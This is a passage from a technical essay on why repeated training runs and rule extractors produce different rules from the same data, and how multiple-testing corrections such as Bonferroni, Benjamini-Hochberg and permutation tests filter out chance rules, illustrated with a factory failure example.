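| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The accuracies differ by less than their margins of error, about two points each. Yet an analyst with only the logistic regression would conclude that revolving credit matters most, and one with only the additive model would conclude that it doesn't matter at all.

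### Which differences go away with more data?

Parikh sorts the causes of this variety into statistical, structural and procedural ones.

Statistical multiplicity comes from having a limited number of noisy records. The gap between a model's error in the sample and its error in the population shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records halve it. Models whose true errors differ by less than this gap look equally good. The factory's Monday rule, for example, survives because the records contain only five blue machines built on a Monday. With 10,000 machines there would be about 50, of which about five would fail. The rule's confidence would then be about 10 per cent, which no program would accept.

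Rudin and colleagues describe how noise in the outcomes indirectly makes the problem worse. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, which widens the gap between training error and test error. Analysts notice the overfitting and switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models tends to be nearly as good as the best.

Collecting more records of the same type does not remove structural multiplicity. According to Parikh, it arises when the error has many separate low points, as it does in neural networks, or when the data lack information that would distinguish the explanations. At the factory, the fan runs at full speed on every hot, overloaded machine, so a million more records of working machines would leave the heat rule and the fan rule equally accurate. Distinguishing them requires a different kind of data, such as a trial in which an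 engineer sets the fan speed by hand.

Procedural multiplicity comes from the practitioner's choices, such as the search method, the time limit, the starting weights and the kinds of model considered. Because the factory's program stops after a fixed time, one run can miss a rule that another happens to try early. A longer search would remove that difference.

Parikh states that statistical multiplicity vanishes with unlimited data, but this happens only if the margin shrinks too. If the margin stays at 1.5 points, rule sets with the tag rule remain in the factory's Rashomon set however much data is collected, because the rule lowers accuracy by only about one point in any sample from that factory. The categories also overlap. Two networks differ only if the error has many low points, a structural cause, and training starts from different weights, a procedural one. Parikh concedes that it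 is hard to attribute a given difference to just one source.

The division is still useful because it helps the analyst choose a remedy. If two runs disagree, the analyst can add records, search longer or run an experiment, but only an experiment would settle the choice between heat and fan.

### Inputs that can replace each other

Suppose a model gives each machine a score of a × hot + b × fan, where "hot" and "fan" are each 1 or 0. If the two are equal in every record, the score is (a + b) × hot, so only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well but suggest three different explanations.

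Many methods add a penalty on the weights to keep the model simple, and the form of the penalty influences which rule a run learns. Suppose two inputs are equal, so that weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 give the same predictions. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours the even split, since 0.25 + 0.25 is less than 1. A penalty on their absolute values is the same for all three. The lasso, a widely used form of linear regression, uses the second kind, and Parikh notes that it picks one variable arbitrarily from a correlated group. When two inputs are almost equal, a few records can change which one is selected.

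The same choice is all-or-nothing for rule learners, because a condition is either in a rule or not. The factory's program rejects any rule that covers the same machines as one it already has, so it keeps whichever of the heat and fan rules it tries first and rejects the other. This alone explains the difference between runs 1 and 2.

The number of equivalent rule sets doubles with each rule that has a perfect substitute. If a problem has ten true rules, each with one such substitute, then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rule sets contain one version of each rule, and all of them give identical answers. If each run produces one of these sets at random, two runs share five rules on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 5/15, or 0.33. Two runs can therefore have an overlap this low even when they found the same ten patterns.

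### A near tie at the first split

Most programs that build decision trees are greedy. They choose the test that sorts the cases best at the current step, divide the cases by the result, and repeat this on each part. They never go back to check whether a different first test would have led to a better tree.

Suppose the factory builds a tree from the records of 100 machines, half of which failed. "Hot" sorts 80 of them correctly and "fan at full speed" sorts 79. The two conditions give different results for only five machines, all sound and at normal load. Three of these are cool but have a fan stuck at full speed, so only "hot" sorts them correctly. The other two are hot but have a dead fan, so only the fan condition sorts them correctly. "Hot" becomes the first test because it sorts one more machine correctly.

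The factory then draws a slightly different sample, in which two cool, healthy machines with working fans replace two of the machines with stuck fans. "Hot" still sorts 80 machines correctly, but the fan condition now sorts 81, so it becomes the first test. Both trees then test load and bearing where needed, and each sorts all 100 machines in its sample correctly.

| Rules for failure when "hot" comes first | Rules for failure when "fan" comes first |
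|---|---|
| hot AND overloaded | fan at full speed AND overloaded |
| hot AND normal load AND worn bearing | fan at full speed AND normal load AND worn bearing |
| cool AND worn bearing | fan not at full speed AND worn bearing |

The two trees have no rule in common by exact matching, so changing two records out of 100  lowered the Jaccard index from 1 to 0. Even the bearing rule is different, although heat and fan have nothing to do with worn bearings. This is because the first test splits the machines with worn bearings into two groups, which adds an unnecessary condition to each resulting rule.

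Besides being unstable, greedy search can miss the best trees. Parikh cites research in which CART, a standard greedy program, rarely produced trees in the Rashomon set of the best small trees. Two greedy runs can therefore be about equally accurate and both produce worse trees than the best ones possible for the data.

Searching every rule set would avoid such near ties, but M candidate rules can form 2ᴹ − 1 rule sets, which is over a billion for 30 candidates. Ciaperoni and colleagues shorten the search by using the fact that adding a rule never removes a false alarm caused by earlier rules and always adds λ to the score. If the false alarms and length penalty of a partial rule set already exceed the threshold, the program can skip every extension of it. They also offer faster methods that sample the Rashomon set or estimate its size. A complete list of the Rashomon set is always the same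 for the same records and settings, so the random order of the search no longer matters. But the list will contain both the heat version and the fan version, so someone still has to choose between them.

### Starting weights and final rounding

Some programs learn rules by training a neural network in which each condition in a candidate rule has a weight between 0 and 1. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. At the end, the program rounds every weight, keeping conditions with weights above 0.5 and dropping those with lower weights.

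The starting weights can decide which rule a run learns. Suppose a rule about overloaded machines has weight a for "hot" and weight b for "fan at full speed", and the error is smallest when a + b = 1. The two inputs are equal in every record, so each training step changes a and b by the same amount, and the records cannot affect which weight is larger. If training starts at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, it ends at 0.6 and 0.4, and rounding leaves "hot AND overloaded". If it starts at 0.1 and 0.3, it ends at 0.4 and 0.6, and rounding leaves "fan at full speed AND overloaded".

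Rounding can also remove a pattern. If we add a warning lamp that lights up whenever the motor is hot and start all three weights at 0.1, each weight ends at 0.33 and rounds to zero. The rule becomes IF overloaded THEN failure, which covers machines that run cool and never fail. The network's accuracy before rounding is therefore a poor guide to the rules after rounding, and a fair comparison of runs has to measure both. Any method that rounds turns small differences into all-or-nothing ones, although a penalty on the weights or a different training method would change these numbers.

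In larger networks, many differences in weights don't matter. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves all the answers unchanged, so a layer of six units has 6! = 720 arrangements that compute the same thing. Parikh also reports that changing the random seed often yields networks with different weights but similar reasoning. More distinct solutions appear in Parikh's example of image classifiers that researchers deliberately trained to differ. One model recognized a tiger by "orange" and "stripes", another by "stalker" and "hunter", and another by "jungle" and "bush". The example shows how much variety the data allow, but because the researchers trained for that variety, it doesn't show how much of it would result from changing the seed alone.

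### Ordinary training can blend two rules

In the examples so far, each run learned one of several available rules, but a run can also learn a mixture of them. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, built data sets in which they knew every correct rule in advance. In the simplest one, each case is a point with coordinates x and y between −10 and 10. One rule assigns a point to class 1 if x is positive, and the other does so if y is positive. The training data contain only points where the two rules agree, so both fit perfectly.

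A neural network with ordinary training learned a combination of the two rules rather than either one alone, and this combination also fits the training data. An ideal even blend would be "x + y is positive". Over the whole square, that blend agrees with each rule on 75 per cent of the points, because it matches both rules where they agree and matches each one on half of the points where they disagree.

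A larger test had eight inputs and four known rules, each based on its own pair of inputs. Ross and colleagues trained four standard types of model on data where all four rules agreed, then tested each model against one rule at a time on data where the rules disagreed.

| Accuracy on | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
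| Rule 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Rule 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Rule 3 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Rule 4 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A model that had learned one of the rules cleanly would score close to 1.00 in that rule's row, while a coin flip would score 0.50. No model comes near 1.00. The decision tree matters most here because a person can read its rules. Those rules were perfect on the training data, but they were fragments of several true rules.

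To recover the separate rules, Ross and colleagues trained several networks together and added a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same small changes in the input. For each pair of networks, the penalty is

λ × cos²(angle between their gradients)

where a network's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input alters its output fastest. The penalty is zero when the two directions are at right angles. With λ = 0.1, the networks came close to the known rules in both tests. They also did so for a pair of rules that both used x and y (the signs of 2xy and x² − y²), which no method that merely selects inputs could have separated.

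The evidence comes from artificial data with every case where the rules disagree removed, and the researchers knew how many rules to look for. Real records usually contain a few cases that separate the candidate rules, such as machines with broken fans. Still, the experiment shows that a run can be accurate without finding any of the true patterns.

### Is the difference in the network or in the extraction?

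An analyst can compare two averages to tell whether retrained networks differ or only the extraction does. The first, d₁, is the average disagreement (one minus the Jaccard index) between rule sets extracted repeatedly from one network, with only the extractor's random choices changing. The second, d₂, is the average disagreement between rule sets extracted once from each of several retrained networks. If d₁ is almost as large as d₂, retraining has added little disagreement. If d₁ is close to zero and d₂ is large, the disagreement appears only when the network changes. Measuring d₁ on a few more networks helps check whether the first one was unusual.

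An extractor that always returns the same rules for the same network has a d₁ of zero, but it can still contribute to differences between runs. Suppose it fits a greedy tree to each network's answers, and two networks differ in two answers out of 100. As in the factory's near tie, the extractor could magnify this small difference so much that the trees share no rules. A useful control therefore also varies the choices that a fixed extractor holds constant, such as which cases it submits to the network.

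In 2007, Johansson and colleagues extracted rules from ensembles of neural networks, which combine the answers of several networks, using publicly available data sets. Their extractor used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves candidate rules through random changes and selection, so its results varied between runs. They found that one opaque model normally yields several different rule sets, all with high and similar accuracy. They concluded that consistency is a useless criterion here, because there is no reason to call one of these rule sets superior, and that having several accurate and readable descriptions is an advantage. In another experiment, they combined many extracted trees to estimate probabilities, which works only because the trees differ.

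Their argument holds if the rules are used to predict outcomes or describe how inputs relate to them, but not if they are used to explain how the model reaches its answers. Suppose the factory's network gives a large weight to temperature and none to fan speed. The heat rule and the fan rule both reproduce the network's answers on the records, but only the heat rule is based on an input that the network uses. Stopping the fan on a hot, overloaded machine would reverse the fan rule's prediction but leave the network's unchanged. Several rule sets can be accurate at once, but where they conflict about what the network computes, at most one can be right, and high accuracy doesn't show which.

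Exact extraction, such as Lal and Mithal's method, removes part of the uncertainty. They compared it with a tree fitted to the network's answers on the training data. On census income data, the tree agreed with the network on 94.9 per cent of all test cases, but on only 85.5 per cent of those the network got wrong. On a data set about cars, the tree reproduced 38.5 per cent of the network's wrong answers. An approximate extractor is thus least reliable on the network's errors, which are what someone checking a model for faults most wants to understand.

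An exact list of rules can be very long. Lal and Mithal's network for the income data had only nine inner units, yet the exact list for its positive answers had 12,802 rules. All but 553 of these described combinations of inputs that never occurred in the training data. Used alone, those 553 gave the same answer as the network on 99.2 per cent of the test cases.

Even exact rules depend on how the extractor writes them. To save computing time, Lal and Mithal's program takes the inputs in a fixed order, and a rule can mention an input only if it also specifies every earlier one. Take a network that predicts failure exactly when a machine is hot and overloaded or has a worn bearing. If the order is bearing, temperature, load, two rules are enough:

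- worn bearing
- sound bearing AND hot AND overloaded

If the order is temperature, load, bearing, it takes four:

- hot AND overloaded
- hot AND normal load AND worn bearing
- cool AND overloaded AND worn bearing
- cool AND normal load AND worn bearing

Both lists are correct for every machine, but no rule in one exactly matches a rule in the other. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order breaks rules into narrower fragments. The ambiguity is harmless if the analyst uses the same order for every network and compares the networks' answers as well as the wording of their rules. Lal and Mithal's income data have 108,864 possible combinations of inputs, few enough for a computer to check whether two networks give the same answer for every one.

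### One network, several descriptions

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have run into the same problem with other kinds of explanation. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites the internal signals of a language model as combinations of a few "features" from a long list. People can often label a feature, for instance as responding to percentage signs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed, which amounts to extracting features repeatedly from one network. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the two features were similar enough.

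For the small model Pythia 160M, two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 features, had 42 per cent of them in common. For the larger Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, the share was 30 per cent. Many of the unmatched features still had clear meanings, so a good label didn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's signals, not a complete list of what it actually uses. However, the overlap depends on the method, and an older type of autoencoder was more stable.

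In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on signals from the language model GPT-2. By a somewhat looser matching rule, the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Features that almost always reappeared carried most of the information the model needed to predict the next word. Those that almost never reappeared had little effect individually, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them. Together, though, these unstable features covered much the same region of the model's signals in every run. They divided that region differently from run to run, much as the two exact lists above divide the same failing machines. Matching features one by one would therefore overstate how much the runs differ.

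Circuit explanations are not unique either. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour on some task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inner layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as a combination of logical steps such as AND and OR. When they repeated the experiment with other seeds, tasks and network sizes, no network had exactly one such interpretation, and the number of interpretations rose steeply with network size.

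Méloux and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over from these tiny networks to large language models. They found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several tasks at once, up to four, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that groups of neurons sufficient for a behaviour need not be unique in pretrained language models either. It also reports that two common ways of switching neurons off, setting them to zero and replacing their values with values from other inputs, led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis of circuits and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

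## How do chance patterns become rules, and how many should be expected?

Some rules that appear in one training run but not another describe coincidences in the records. A learning program tries many combinations of conditions, and a few match the outcome well by luck. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many such rules to expect. Several methods keep most of them out, but each also discards some true rules.

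### False rules and false alarms

A false-positive rule is a general statement based on a coincidence. Hämäläinen and Webb (2019) call such a rule a "false discovery" in *A tutorial on statistically sound pattern discovery*. It differs from a false-positive prediction, which is a single wrong answer, such as a failure warning for a machine that keeps running.

Counting wrong predictions on the training records won't show which rules are coincidences. At the factory, the tag rule gives ten false alarms but reflects a real link, while the Monday rule gives none in the records but is a coincidence.

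### Why a long search finds strong coincidences

Suppose an analyst has twenty yes-or-no inputs and looks for rules with one to three conditions that predict failure. Each input gives two conditions, such as "hot" and "not hot", so there are 40 rules with one condition. The 190 pairs of inputs give four rules each, or 760, and the 1,140 triples give eight each, or 9,120, for a total of 9,920 candidate rules.

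Now suppose that none of the inputs matters and machines fail at random. A rule's p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the observed one if the rule's conditions had nothing to do with the outcome. The usual test accepts a rule if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so each of the 9,920 candidates has a 5 per cent chance of passing. On average, about 0.05 × 9,920 = 496 rules pass, and all of them are false. Overlap between rules doesn't change this average, but overlapping rules tend to pass or fail together, so the number in any one data set can be far from 496.

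Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, gives the chance of accepting at least one false rule when n independent rules each face a test with limit κ:

1 − (1 − κ)ⁿ

With κ = 0.05, the chance passes one half at 14 rules and reaches 99.4 per cent at 100.

The rules that a search returns can also look very strong. Suppose a fair coin decides the outcome of each of 100 records, and every three-condition rule covers 12 of them, about an eighth. A typical rule is right for six of its 12 records. The chance that it is right for all 12 is 1 in 2¹², or 1 in 4,096, so among 9,120 such rules, about 9,120/4,096 = 2.2 should be perfect. The analyst would find about two rules with 100 per cent confidence even though nothing in the data predicts the outcome, and on new records both would be right about half the time.

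Webb relates this to the multiple comparisons problem, the subject of Jensen and Cohen's *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (2000). An ordinary test is valid for a single rule that the analyst chose before looking at the data, but not for the best of 9,920 rules, because the search picked that rule for its high score, which is usually partly luck.

### Why narrow rules are the most exposed

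Coincidences are more common among rules with more conditions, because each rule covers fewer records and there are many more such rules. The table shows how many rules reach a confidence of at least 80 per cent by luck in the same 100 coin-flip records.

| Conditions | Candidates | Records covered | Correct records needed | Chance for one rule | Expected false rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 0.001% | 0.0005 |
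| 2 | 760 | 25 | 20 | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 12 | 10 | 1.9% | 176 |

Almost all of the false rules have three conditions. A program that accepts any rule with 80 per cent confidence would return nearly 180 rules here.

Raising the required confidence is a poor remedy, because confidence ignores how many records a rule covers. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Zhang and Wong, 2012) gives an example with 1,000 records, half of which have the outcome. A rule that covers five records and is right every time has a p-value of 0.062, so it fails even the 5 per cent test. In the paper's data on 1,000 loan applicants in Germany, 70 per cent of whom were good risks, requiring 85 per cent confidence kept 834 rules with p-values above 0.0001, too weak to survive a correction for the size of the search. Requiring 90 per cent discarded 247 rules with p-values below 0.000001.

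The factory's Monday rule is narrow too. If 100 of 1,000 machines fail, the chance that five machines picked at random all fail is about 0.000009, or 1 in 110,000. A group of five failures is still weaker evidence than it seems, because build dates, colours and other details can single out a huge number of small groups. Among 110,000 groups of five, one on average would consist entirely of failures.

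### Bonferroni: a stricter limit for every rule

The Bonferroni correction sets a p-value limit by dividing the analyst's acceptable risk of getting at least one false rule, usually 5 per cent, by the number of candidates. For 9,920 candidates, the limit is 0.05/9,920, or about 0.000005. The program accepts a rule only if its p-value is at or below that limit.

The correction requires each p-value to be valid on its own, which usually means the records must be independent and come from one population. It holds however the rules relate to one another, which is useful because rules that share conditions are closely related.

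The drawback is that weak or narrow rules can't pass. In the coin-flip setting, a rule that is right for all 12 of its records has a p-value of 1/4,096, or 0.00024, so the program rejects it even if the pattern is real. A perfect rule would have to cover at least 18 records to pass, since 1/2¹⁸ is about 0.000004.

Whether a rule passes depends on the number of candidates searched as well as the data. If the factory's program searched 9,920 candidates, the Monday rule fails because its probability of 0.000009 is above the limit of 0.000005. If the program had searched only the 28 candidates from the earlier calculation, the limit would be 0.0018 and the rule would pass. The heat rule passes either way, since the chance that 60 random machines all fail is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

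A program has to divide its significance limit by the number of rules from which it chose, including those it discarded along the way. Webb points out that a common mistake is to pick out the rules that look strongest, test only those, and divide by the number of tests. Suppose a program takes the 100 best of the 9,920 candidates and uses a limit of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The two perfect coincidences in the coin-flip data are sure to be among the 100, and they pass because their p-value is 0.00024.

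Candidate rules are hard to count when they are extracted from a neural network. Training has already used the outcomes to select which patterns the network represents, so the few extracted rules come from a larger set of candidates that nobody recorded. A safe count would include every rule the extractor could have produced. Retraining several times and keeping the most striking rules from all the runs also increases the number of candidates.

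Webb (2008), in *Layered Critical Values*, divides the risk unevenly to keep some true rules that an even split would reject. For example, the analyst could give a third of the 5 per cent to each rule length, which sets the limits at 0.0004 for one condition, 0.00002 for two and 0.000002 for three. The total risk is still at most 5 per cent, but the test becomes easier for short rules and harder for long ones. The Monday rule, which has two conditions, would now pass, so the factory would be one of the unlucky cases that a 5 per cent risk allows.

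### Benjamini-Hochberg: a limit on the share of false rules

An analyst who plans to check the results later may accept a few false rules if most of the list is sound. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false rules among the accepted ones. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position i for which

pᵢ ≤ i × 0.05/m

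The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the candidate rules by p-value, smallest first, and gives each a limit equal to 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of candidates. It finds the lowest-ranked rule whose p-value is at or below its limit, then accepts that rule and every rule ranked above it. With 9,920 candidates, the limit is about 0.000005 for the first rule, 0.00001 for the second and 0.0005 for the hundredth. If the hundredth p-value is within its limit, the procedure accepts at least 100 rules. On average over many such analyses, no more than 5 per cent of the accepted rules should be false.

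Liu and colleagues consider this a better fit for exploratory searches than limiting the chance of accepting even one false rule. It misses fewer true rules, but it gives no assurance about any particular rule on the list. At the factory, the heat and bearing rules have far smaller p-values than the Monday rule, so the Monday rule ranks third at best. The limit for third place is 0.000015, so the procedure accepts the Monday rule, which Bonferroni rejects.

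The standard guarantee also requires the p-values to be independent or related in certain positive ways. Rules often break this condition. Webb notes that some hypotheses in a rule search exclude each other. For example, if pregnancy is positively associated with being female, it cannot also be positively associated with being male. Another version of the procedure works under any dependence, but its stricter limits make it miss more true rules.

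### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

Instead of calculating how strong a coincidence could be, the analyst can produce coincidences and look. This takes five steps:

1. Keep the inputs of every record and shuffle the outcomes among the records, which destroys any real link between the two.
2. Run the whole search again and write down the lowest p-value it finds.
3. Repeat this with new shuffles, for example 1,000 times.
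4. Sort the 1,000 lowest p-values and take the 50th smallest as the limit.
5. Accept the rules from the real data whose p-values are at or below it.

Only about 5 per cent of the shuffled data sets contain a rule that passes this limit, so the risk of finding any false rule in data without real links is about 5 per cent, as with Bonferroni. The limit is usually less strict than Bonferroni's because it takes account of overlap between rules. If a thousand rules cover almost the same records, Bonferroni counts them as a thousand separate chances for a coincidence, but in the shuffled data they tend to pass or fail together, so they count for little more than one. For the German loan data, with 13,064 candidate rules, Liu and colleagues got a limit of 0.0000038 from Bonferroni and 0.0000183 from shuffling, which is almost five times as high.

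Shuffling assumes that, without a real link, any outcome is equally likely to belong to any record. This assumption fails if, for example, machines come in batches that share a hidden fault. Shuffling breaks up the batches, so the shuffled data contain weaker coincidences than the real data, and the resulting limit lets through too many chance rules. Shuffling only within batches can help.

The main drawback of shuffling the outcomes is computing time. The outcomes don't affect which records a rule covers, so Liu and colleagues could list the candidate rules once and recalculate only the p-values for each shuffle. Their method still took up to tens of times as long as the Bonferroni correction. A neural network's training does depend on the outcomes, so the analyst would have to retrain the network and extract rules again for every shuffle. But nobody has to count the candidates, because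 each shuffle repeats the whole search, even any unrecorded steps.

### Testing on records kept out of the search

The analyst can also split the records at random, search one part and test the resulting rules on the other. The correction then depends only on the number of rules tested on the second part. If the search returns 100 rules, the limit is 0.05/100 = 0.0005, about 100 times as high as Bonferroni's limit for 9,920 candidates. Using the smaller count is correct here because a rule that fit the first part by chance is no more likely to fit the second.

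Suppose three of the five blue Monday machines are in the search part and two are in the held-out part. Both held-out machines failed, but the chance of that is about 1 in 100, far above 0.0005, so the program drops the Monday rule. It would also drop a true rule that covered only two of the held-out machines. Splitting the records leaves fewer for each rule in each part, and a true rule has to be strong enough to stand out in both the search and the test.

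The held-out records also have to be independent of the others, and the analyst can use them only once. An analyst who sees the results, changes the program, retrains and tests again has made the held-out records part of the search. R&D World reports an experiment on pure noise, representing 20,000 patients and 10,000 variables, none of which predicted lung cancer. Reusing held-out data in the standard way made 500 of the variables appear to be significant predictors. This mistake is easy to make when comparing retrained models, because the runs tend to share one test set.

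### What the corrections remove and what they miss

Webb tested the corrections on data without any real patterns. He generated 100 data sets, each with 10,000 records and 100 yes-or-no variables that were independent of one another. Each rule could have up to four conditions and any variable as its outcome, which gave 12.3 billion candidate rules. The program could return at most 1,000 rules per data set.

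| Method | False rules per data set |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent test without correction | 1,000 |
| Bonferroni, with a limit of about 0.000000000004 | 0 |
| Test on held-out half | 0 |

Without a correction, the program reached its maximum every time. The false rules had an average confidence of only 54 per cent and a highest value of 62 per cent, when guessing would give about 50. But each held in at least 320 records, so requiring a minimum number of supporting records would not have removed them unless that minimum was quite high. False rules in large data sets tend to be weak but supported by many records, whereas those in small data sets can have perfect confidence.

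Many rules in real data also passed this severe limit, although Webb had expected none to. Across ten real data sets, the smallest number of rules to pass a Bonferroni limit was 395, in a set of 3,177 gene sequences. Two other sets had more than a million each. Elsewhere, the corrections removed far more. A set of 5,822 insurance customers gave more than 100,000 rules before testing, and the least strict of the sound methods accepted 78 of them. Some of the rejected rules may well be true, since nobody knows all the true rules in real data.

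To count missed rules, Liu and colleagues planted one true rule in otherwise random data. Each data set had 2,000 records, half of them with the outcome, and the rule covered 400. They made 100 data sets for each level of confidence. When the rule's confidence was 55 per cent, none of the corrections could find it, and at 70 per cent they all did. At 60 per cent, with 240 of the 400 covered records having the outcome, they differed:

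- The uncorrected test found the rule every time, but always along with false ones.
- Shuffling found it in almost all of the 100 data sets.
- Bonferroni found it in 44.
- Testing on a held-out half found it in fewer than Bonferroni did.

So a rule that covers a fifth of all records and raises the chance of the outcome from 50 to 60 per cent is more likely than not to fail a Bonferroni-corrected test. When a retrained model's rule fails a corrected test, that is therefore only weak evidence against the rule. Two resampled runs could also disagree about a true rule because it lies near the test's threshold, where small changes in the sample decide whether it passes.

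Liu and colleagues advise against held-out tests because these tests miss so many rules. In *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation*, Liu, Katsevich and colleagues (2020) likewise found a substantial loss from splitting the data when testing single variables. But Webb found more rules with held-out tests than with Bonferroni in seven of his ten real data sets.

The size of the search probably explains much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues considered thousands or tens of thousands of rules, after leaving out those that covered too few records, which is legitimate because coverage doesn't depend on the outcomes. For a search of that size, Bonferroni's limit is strict but manageable, and losing half the records to a held-out test does more harm. Webb's searches often had more than a trillion candidates, and there the benefit of testing fewer rules on the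 held-out records outweighed the loss of data. In his results, held-out testing also improved relative to Bonferroni as the search grew.

### True rules with irrelevant conditions

A rule can pass every test so far and still contain a condition that is there by chance. If a quarter of the hot, overloaded machines are blue, the rule IF hot AND overloaded AND blue THEN failure covers 15 machines, all of which failed. Its p-value is below 10⁻¹⁵, so it would pass any of the corrections. The rule does predict failure, but only because the machines it covers are hot and overloaded.

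Webb explains how one true rule produces many longer ones that add an irrelevant condition. If tea drinkers are more likely to drink coffee, then so are tea drinkers who wear a certain type of footwear. With twenty yes-or-no inputs, a true rule with two conditions has 36 versions with one extra condition, because the extra condition can require a yes or a no from any of the other 18 inputs. Different training runs can return different versions of the same rule.

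Programs can catch irrelevant conditions by comparing a rule with its simpler versions. Webb calls a rule "productive" if its confidence is higher than that of every rule that uses only some of its conditions. "Hot AND overloaded AND blue" is not productive, since both it and "hot AND overloaded" have a confidence of 100 per cent. When the true rule's confidence is below 100 per cent, an irrelevant condition will often raise it a little by luck, so the program also needs to test whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. Webb shows that the several tests needed for a rule with three conditions require no further correction, because a false rule is less likely to be accepted when it has to pass all of them.

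Shuffling all the outcomes doesn't answer this question, because it removes the real link along with the doubtful one. The conditional randomization test that Liu, Katsevich and colleagues study instead replaces the values of one input with random values that keep their usual relation to the other inputs, and checks whether the link to the outcome gets weaker. The test requires a good model of how the inputs relate, and it can't detect an input's separate contribution when another input determines it. If the fan always runs at full speed on hot machines and never runs on cool ones, the replacement values for the fan are the same as the original ones, so the test finds no separate contribution from the fan. Testing heat given the fan finds none from heat either, so the test can't show which of the two rules is right.

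### Keeping only rules that agree in two parts of the data

A different kind of filter keeps a rule if it looks much the same in two separate parts of the data. *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses one in SQRL, a system that derives many rules from training data and counts how often a model's predictions break them. Each rule puts limits on a measurement. For example, one rule is that the box around a person in a street scene has an aspect ratio between 0.35 and 0.57.

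The system lists every rule that fits a template, with the limits left blank. For each rule, it calculates the measurement on training samples and chooses limits that contain 98 per cent of the values. It then does the same on a validation set and compares the two ranges with a Jaccard index, which divides the length they share by the length they cover together. If the validation range for the person rule were 0.36 to 0.60, the index would be 0.21/0.25 = 0.84. The system keeps the rule if the index is above a chosen threshold.

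| Task | Rules generated | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease in patient records | 292,129 | 400 |
| Type of object in photographs | 73,032 | 340 |
| Tone of financial news | 7,878 | 158 |
| Missing values in intensive-care records | 35 | 35 |
| Objects in street scenes | 252 | 252 |

For the street scenes there was no validation set, so those 252 rules did not go through the filter.

Agreement between two parts of the data protects against limits that fit only one sample, but it does not show that a condition matters. In the heart-disease rules, for example, the measurement is the F1 score of a statement such as "smoking implies heart disease" in batches of 4,096 patients. The score is high if the statement flags most of the patients with the disease and few others. Suppose half the patients have heart disease and a fifth have some irrelevant feature. The statement "this feature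 implies heart disease" then has an F1 score of about 0.29 in almost every batch. The ranges from the training and validation sets can therefore agree closely, and the rule can survive, even though the feature and the disease are unrelated. This does no harm when the aim is to check whether a model's predictions resemble the training data, as it was for Naik and colleagues, but it would mislead someone who read the surviving rules as facts about heart disease.

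Naik and colleagues acknowledge that some rules may capture spurious correlations. They argue that few will, because a rule has to hold for 98 per cent of the data and, for example, fewer than 98 per cent of the dogs in their photographs are outdoors. This argument works for rules about individual cases, such as the shape of a person's box. It is weaker for rules about batches, where 98 per cent is the share of batches whose F1 score falls within the limits. A loose link between dogs and the outdoors could meet that threshold if its score were steady from batch to batch.

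Artefact rules would also hold in both parts of the data, so the factory's tag rule would pass this filter. It also passes the Bonferroni limit, because 40 failures among 50 tagged machines are far too many to be explained by chance.

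## What does it show when a rule recurs in many runs?

The factory's tag rule passes the statistical filters and appears in all three training runs. How strongly this repetition suggests that the rule is not a fluke depends on what changed between the runs. Recurring with new random choices is a much weaker test than recurring with new data. Even so, a rule can pass both tests because of a flaw that runs through all the records.

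### Selection frequencies at the factory

The three runs at the factory give these selection frequencies (the share of runs in which each rule appears):

| Conditions for failure | Selection frequency | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| worn bearing | 3/3 | reflective |
| inspection tag | 3/3 | artefact |
| hot AND overloaded | 2/3 | reflective |
| fan at full speed AND overloaded | 1/3 | substitute |
| built on Monday AND blue casing | 1/3 | false-positive |

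An analyst who trusted only the rules found in every run would keep the tag rule and discard the heat rule, which accounts for 60 of the 100 failures. A cut-off of two runs in three would keep the heat rule and remove the fan and Monday rules, but it would also keep the tag rule.

Three runs are also too few to rely on. A rule that the program finds half the time has a 1 in 8 chance of turning up in all three. With 100 independent runs, the standard error of a rule's selection frequency is at most five percentage points.

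### New random choices or new data

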